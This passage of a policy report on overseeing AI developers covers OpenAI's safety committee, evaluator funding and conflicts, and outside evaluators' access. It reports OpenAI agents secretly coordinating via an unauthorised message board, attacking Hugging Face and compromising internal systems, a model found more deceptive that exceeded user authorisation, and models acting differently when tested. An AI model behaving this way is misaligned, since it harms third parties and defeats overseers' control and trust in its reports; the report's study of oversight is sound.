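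Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in directors' duties by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training can correct a director's misunderstanding of the rules, but it will do little to change a director's wish to see the company succeed.

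The overlap most weakens the Foundation's strongest power, replacing the company's directors, because nine of the eleven people who hold that power would be voting on themselves or on close colleagues. James Mill feared that separate bodies would combine because they shared an interest, and here the two boards share most of their members. The same people make up most of the full Foundation board, which appoints the SSC's members. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need the vote of at least one company director to stop a release.

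The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at closing, creates a further conflict of interest. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to give away over the following year. OpenAI presents the stake as a way of tying the charity's resources to the company's long-term success. That helps fund the charity's grants, but it also gives the Foundation a financial reason not to halt a release when it may need to.

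The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would make the SSC favour speed over caution. The concern seems overdone, because the price would have to rise by about 17% a year, and on OpenAI's description the payout depends on the price at the end of the period. A delay of a few weeks in 2026 would hardly affect that price unless OpenAI permanently lost its place to a competitor. The Foundation's ordinary shares are a more immediate incentive to favour speed, since they lose value on the day investors hear bad news.

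### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Besides the two formal requests for delay, Kolter described many times when the committee had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", and some of these requests had also delayed a model.

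That phrase suggests that the committee routinely examines at least some models before release, which is closer to approval than to an emergency veto. It also suggests that the committee can slow a release without a confrontation. The company may find it easier to accept a request for more data than an order to stop, which might explain why Kolter had met no pushback.

Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The two formal requests could have been for two-day delays to finish paperwork or two-month delays to fix dangerous faults. He was also describing his own committee's work. But he gave the evidence in court, and he would have risked being contradicted with the company's records if he had invented the requests.

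OpenAI's written procedures give the committee a smaller role. Its Preparedness Framework, the main document on when a model is safe to release, assigns judgments about dangerous capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore did not mention the SSC's agreed power to require safeguards or halt a release. The committee still has that legal power, but employees who follow the framework might not think of the committee when something goes wrong.

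### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from the company's disclosures and press reports. On 12 May AI agents that should have been isolated from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

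OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. Its technical report showed that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

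The SSC is best known for its power to halt releases, which was of little use here because no release was involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. The committee's remit covers safety practices in model development, so it could probably have demanded better isolation or a pause in testing. But a release gives a committee an obvious moment to step in. Nothing public suggests that staff had to consult the committee before they started an evaluation, or before they restarted one three days after a crash.

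Even after OpenAI published its technical report, Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had informed the SSC of the earlier failures. Either the committee knew and apparently let the tests continue, or staff were making serious safety decisions without telling the body responsible for overseeing them. The two possibilities call for different reforms.

After the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The committee was the natural supervisor, since it has authority over safety practices and its chair is not a company director. But a full inquiry would also cover whether the committee had overseen those practices properly before July, which the committee is in a poor position to judge. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated at OpenAI, concentrated on the agents' behavior.

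### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them accurately what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor (cited in Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

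The public evidence suggests that the company made the decision. Jain works for the company, the tests were internal, and neither her published explanation nor the news report mentions the SSC or the Foundation. Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The committee may have asked questions privately, as Kolter said it had done with other models. His two formal requests became widely known only because of a lawsuit. But without similar evidence in this case, the SSC cannot be credited with stopping GPT-6.1 Astra.

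The decision counts in the company's favour. It came just before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had also paused a significant number of its training and testing workloads in August until they met stricter security rules. Managers who cared only about the next quarter's sales would probably not have taken either step.

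OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and businesses have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Jackson objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's judgment at all. He argued that a private company should not decide whether its own product is safe enough to release, especially when its rivals may be less careful, and he wanted governments to assess models instead.

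If management regularly stops unsafe models itself, the SSC will have few objections on record, even if its members are brave and competent. The committee would show its independence most clearly by stopping a model that management had declared safe and wanted to release, but no such case is public.

### Part-time members and a missing report

Whitmer's main worry in 2025 was that four part-time volunteers would have to stand up to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. He thought the members were a reasonably good team, but wanted the committee to have its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but the appointments it has announced are for grantmaking and general operations, not for overseeing the company.

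The SSC's lack of a technical staff is odd, because the Foundation could afford one. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, 1% of what the Foundation planned to give away. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what support the company must supply, the Foundation's board has the final word. The board could therefore require the company to provide a technical staff now, although nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company.

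The board may not see oversight as the Foundation's main job. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and it makes sense for the company to do most of that research. But in his answer he did not mention the Foundation's duty to check the result. In March, the Foundation announced that it would recruit an executive director to oversee grants, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

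The company's first annual report on its mission could settle some of these questions. Not For Private Gain expected it soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December. OpenAI may not be in breach yet, because the memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, and a report on a full year has to come out after the year ends.

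Even a report published on time might contain little useful information, because the memorandum requires it to demonstrate progress towards the mission but does not list what it must include. The company could fill it with accounts of medical research and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain asked for specific facts, including the committee's budget and staff, what OpenAI told the committee about each incident and when, and every time the committee had required safeguards or a delay. OpenAI could publish most of these without helping competitors or hackers.

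### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general are the only overseers in this arrangement whom neither OpenAI nor its Foundation appoints. Before the restructuring they had broad authority, because a charity managed the whole business. Under the December 2024 plan they would have lost nearly all of it. Their authority is now narrower than before the restructuring and centres on the Foundation's remaining powers and the specific promises OpenAI made. Not For Private Gain suggested they might still do more in practice, since they now have regular meetings and a list of terms to check.

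In principle, an attorney general could sue if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Such a case would be hard to win because the state would have to show why the members acted as they did, and a committee that had recorded a plausible safety argument would have a good defence. A claim that OpenAI had never published its annual report would be much easier to prove.

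California's agreement has some force. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors, which may be long enough to ask a judge to intervene. Changes to the SSC's authority, however, require only "advance notice", with no minimum period, and OpenAI does not need the attorney general's permission in either case.

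The state can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Its lawyers must find and pay for their own technical advice if they want to know whether the SSC was right to approve a particular model.

California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. A state that wants to keep a large employer might hesitate to punish it, but the attorney general still sued OpenAI about a year after signing the agreement.

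Private enforcement is less likely. Whitmer thought that shareholders could now sue the company for putting profit ahead of the mission on safety, but they would together need to hold at least 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Few investors hold that much, and those who do would usually lose money from a delay.

Lawsuits also come late. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's staff had taken three days in July to repair the crashed server and restart the tests.

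## Who pays the overseer

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee mostly earn their living elsewhere. But outside evaluators must cover salaries and computing bills, and the companies they examine are among the few organisations willing to pay for the work.

A client that pays for a report every year and chooses the evaluator each time can influence the evaluator without offering a bribe, because an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to soften the current report. Competition adds to the pressure, since a client who dislikes one evaluator's standards can go to another. Lenient evaluators then attract more clients, and strict ones may go out of business. Paying the same fee whatever the evaluator finds does not prevent this, because the client can still hire someone else next time.

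The pressure grows when the evaluator also sells the client something else. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen stood to lose more than its audit fees if it upset Enron. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

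An evaluator has more to lose from a critical report if it also does other business with the developer. Suppose it makes a profit of $300,000 a year from testing the developer's models and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the report's expected cost is 0.2 × $1.5 million, or $300,000. If the evaluator also makes $3 million a year from other business with the developer over the same five years, and would lose that along with the contract, the expected cost rises to 0.2 × $16.5 million, or $3.3 million.

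### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

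*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, that tested a different system. The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have these private audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

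In the new scheme, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

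Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants outside the scheme, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
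| Re-check readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that passed in audits but not in re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The new scheme cut false passes by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

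Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. A comparison of each firm's reports across the two groups found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new scheme. The same firms therefore reported differently depending on who chose and paid them, so the scheme cannot have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants in the new scheme responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was clear only for water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reporting because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The average effect also depends partly on a few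 very high readings among the other plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Every plant in the new scheme was subject to random assignment of auditors, central payment, re-checks and bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. There is some evidence that the bonuses mattered. The pollution that auditors reported in the new scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomise that timing, so something else might have changed too. They thought the parts depended on one another, because re-checks would do little if a plant could still hire a lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

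Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instruments, but two honest and competent teams might disagree about whether an AI model is deceptive. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would therefore be difficult, but assigning them at random and paying them centrally would not require anyone to know the right answer.

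Weaker reforms may not be enough. Gujarat's old system had certification, rotation and penalties on paper, and the auditors still falsified their readings. Rotation does not help much if the next client also wants a lenient auditor.

### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

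In 2012 the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied how charging bond issuers affects ratings, using the four years when Moody's charged them and Standard & Poor's did not. In those years Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where pleasing the issuer was worth most. Standard & Poor's chose when to switch, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. But comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, such as a general change in the economy.

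Later evidence is consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared a credit rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

By the 2000s, issuers were paying credit rating agencies to rate bonds backed by home loans. The US Congress's commission on the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies had also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so fees were not the only cause of the inflated ratings.

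After the financial crisis began, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front. This made the fee less dependent on the result, but issuers could still choose which agency to hire.

Going back to having investors pay for credit ratings is difficult, because one investor can buy a rating and easily share it with others. AI evaluations have a similar problem. Anyone can read a published report about a model's dangers, so few people other than the developer and charitable donors have a reason to pay for one.

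### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also pay for oversight in advance. In December 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, and expected the money to last about six years. The trust pays the Board's members and staff, and because it is irrevocable, Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta added $150 million in July 2022.

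The first payment came to about $22 million a year. The trust would have needed about $540 million to spend that much indefinitely by drawing 4% of its capital a year. A trust that spends its capital eventually needs more money, and the company decides whether to give it. Meta's arrangement protects members from punishment for past rulings, but they might still worry about the next contribution.

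Meta also picked the Board's four original co-chairs, chose the other 16 founding members jointly with them, and appointed the first trustees. The Board has had much more say over its membership since then. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling.

Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding rulings by the Board on posts, which Meta must follow unless doing so would break the law, and more than 300 recommendations about wider policy, which Meta may reject. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though partial adoption may leave out whatever the company found inconvenient.

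In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

In January 2025 Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, without first asking the Board for a formal opinion. These changes affected far more posts than the Board could review. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and without explaining whether it had assessed their effects on human rights. It also overruled Meta's decisions to leave up three posts supporting the 2024 riots in Britain. Meta had to remove the three posts, but it could keep the new policy.

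Nothing suggests that worries about money kept Meta's Oversight Board quiet. It was weak in 2025 because its mandate gave it no veto over policy. Its record is also limited evidence about what would happen at an AI company, since delaying a major model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while Meta loses almost nothing by removing a post.

### METR's refusal of company money

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It relies on donors instead. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It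 also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Because its money comes from many sources, METR could probably survive losing any one of them.

However, METR does accept large numbers of free tokens from the companies it assesses. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, explained that several companies provide free access for research even when METR is not evaluating a particular model for them. If a company withdrew this access, METR could use its donations to buy access to public models, but not to models the company had not released.

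METR still needs an invitation from the developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company that doesn't pay its evaluators can still prefer ones it expects to get on with. METR's large budget makes it less likely to give in to a developer to keep its invitation, since its staff would still have jobs if Anthropic turned them away.

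### Donors who hold shares and staff who used to

Critics argue that the companies' interests still influence METR through its donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, the charities that their investors fund and the groups that evaluate them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for environmental inspectors. He thinks the structure gives the public good reason to doubt the evaluators, whatever the intentions of the people involved, though he does not accuse particular evaluators of dishonesty.

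In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had helped fund charities that supported METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Good Ventures, a foundation, and Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants.

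The part about the Anthropic stake is well supported. Forbes reported that the couple moved a stake of up to 0.8% of the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion. The link to METR is less clear. METR's published list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool many people's donations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Moskovitz said they were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

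A charity that holds shares in an AI developer, as the OpenAI Foundation does in OpenAI, has less to give away if a damaging report lowers their value. If Anthropic's value fell by 1%, the holder of a 0.8% stake would lose about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. Donors with such a stake have some reason to prefer gentle evaluators. They may also have given the money because they fear an AI catastrophe, in which case they would prefer evaluators who look hard for danger. Nobody has shown that either preference changed any of METR's findings.

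A donor's influence also works less directly than a client's. In Gujarat, a plant could punish an auditor by hiring another one the next year, and nobody else would notice. A foundation that dropped METR after a critical report would attract suspicion, and METR has other donors. Donors probably have more influence earlier, when they decide which groups to support. If they mostly fund people who share their outlook, those groups may have the same blind spots even if nobody presses them to change a report.

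Some evaluators depend more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger donations to the nonprofit, which tracks AI progress and builds tests of models' abilities. Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 and about $12 million in the previous year and a half. Because the amounts are public, readers can judge how much Epoch AI depends on this donor.

Epoch AI learned the value of disclosure by revealing too late who had funded FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from saying so until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained its model on the problems, but outsiders had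 less reason to trust the score once they learned who had paid.

Overseers are also tied to developers through their staff. METR employs people who used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae, and Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Former employees of a private company may still hold its shares, because they often cannot sell them for years. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about evaluators who hope for a job at a company they assess.

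METR tests for such conflicts by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. It tries to reduce conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is stricter, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in Apollo's evaluation of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Waiting periods would reduce the influence of a possible future job, but they would also make recruitment harder in a field with few experts.

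### Evaluators who charge the developer

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluation should become a normal industry with normal pay. This argument has some merit, because donors' interests change and fees may support more evaluators than charity can. Apollo refuses payment that depends on its findings and, outside its contracts, takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but a company can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

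In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for this testing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

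The fee itself may not give Anthropic much power over Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty's managers would notice losing such a client much more.

The companies' other business is a greater concern. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture makes money by helping its customers use Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product that Accenture, its parent company, was selling.

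On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter about evaluators inside AI companies. They wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers and no pay that depended on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published the letter, and the letter's conditions suit nonprofits better than large consultancies. The minimum conditions did not cover donors who hold shares in the developers, which is the main complaint against some nonprofits. But the condition about other business, which Enron's auditor would have failed, is still a good one.

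Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) similarly says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Faculty meets that standard while Anthropic pays for its work.

There are still some reasons to expect useful work from Accenture. Its customers want to know about Claude's faults before they rely on it. Missing a danger could also damage Accenture's reputation, though Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect too and still approved Enron's accounts. The agreement is also non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Anthropic would use other evaluators and that Accenture would evaluate other developers. If METR and Faculty both examine the same model and only METR finds a serious problem, outsiders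 will have a reason to ask why.

### What each payment scheme leaves to the developer

The main proposals for paying evaluators take different powers away from the developer.

| Scheme | What the developer can no longer do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on other business | Reward an evaluator with consulting or sales contracts | Choose the evaluator, agree the fee and decide whether to renew it |
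| Funding by donors | Cut the evaluator's pay | Refuse to admit the evaluator or withdraw free use of models |
| Voluntary pooled fund that selects evaluators | Choose and pay its own evaluator | Stop contributing and try to influence the fund's rules |
| Compulsory levy | Stop contributing | Lobby the government that sets the levy |
| Random assignment | Look for a lenient evaluator | Object to an evaluator on security grounds |
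| Endowment | Take the money back | Decide how much to give at the start and whether to add more |

A ban on other business is the easiest of these to adopt. The United States adopted a version for company auditors after Enron, but the companies still paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors paid by the companies they audit.

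Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its investment in developing general-purpose AI, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. However, they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. This would give the companies considerable influence while the fund's rules were being written.

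The proposed figures already look small. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture. A company contributing 0.05% of its AI spending would have to spend $400 billion a year on AI to match that. A fund of the proposed size could still pay for a good deal of testing, but developers could easily outspend it on evaluators they chose themselves and then publicise the more favourable results.

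A voluntary fund also depends on its largest contributors. If five companies gave equal amounts and one left after a critical report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. A levy set by law avoids this because no single company can withhold its share in protest. The US body that oversees company auditors, which Congress created in 2002, gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. However, a government that controls a levy gains control over the overseer that depends on it.

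Random assignment most directly addresses the risk that a developer will shop for a lenient evaluator. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to choose from, whereas very few groups can currently examine a frontier model in depth. Random assignment can still help when the pool is small, if the developer cannot reject the result. But a right to screen evaluators, such as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff, could defeat its purpose. If only three groups are qualified and the developer can reject two of them on security grounds, it can in effect choose the third. Someone other than the developer would need to do the vetting, or at least hear appeals.

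The evidence from Gujarat favours combining these schemes. A fund with secure income could assign evaluators at random, pay them enough to do the work properly and bar them from other business with the developer. It would also need to pay a second team to repeat some of the tests, because evaluators who are free of commercial pressure can still be careless. The second team would need the same access to the model as the first, and the developer currently decides whether to grant it.

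## Access and publication: outside evaluators inside AI companies

A developer can shape an evaluator's report even if it cannot dismiss or bribe the evaluator, because the developer decides what the evaluator sees, whom it may question and what it may publish. METR takes no money from AI companies, but METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information. Lawyers might reasonably check such a post for trade secrets, but the communications team's right to approve it is harder to justify, because such teams usually protect the company's reputation.

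Limits on access are less visible than limits on publication, because nobody has to change a word of the evaluator's report.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending the model questions. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

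Apollo would gain business from this, but the incident supports its case. The main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

Working inside a company also makes an evaluator more dependent on it. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices, on its computers and under a confidentiality agreement, whereas someone who tests a public model from home can publish the results without anyone's permission.

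### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated the attack while OpenAI was still conducting its own inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The investigators could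 therefore explain what the agents had done, but not why the company had failed to stop them.

METR had just published a list of questions for such cases. Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched it, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. For the last of these, METR had wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder.

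The investigators' first visit lasted two days. They had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. They received a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts only on the last visit, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together came to about 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had little more than a fifth of the eventual total during their first two visits.

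The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term in many of the agents' messages, meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

To check whether the new set was complete, they also took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each. From this they estimated that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They still had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not edited the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

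OpenAI also provided roughly $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length during a busy period. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

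The investigators made further changes to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They said this had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their substantive claims.

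Few overseers have described their own dependence as frankly as METR. It had no fee at stake, but it and every other group could lose the next investigation. That concern is reasonable and public-spirited, but it means the authors softened or kept certain things partly with future developers in mind, and readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about losing access.

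METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system during much the same weeks as the other project, but under different rules. Each group sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The two groups had the right to disclose redactions in the other project, and the terms differed because each contract was negotiated separately.

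### September's promises

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters. Anthropic also pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi.

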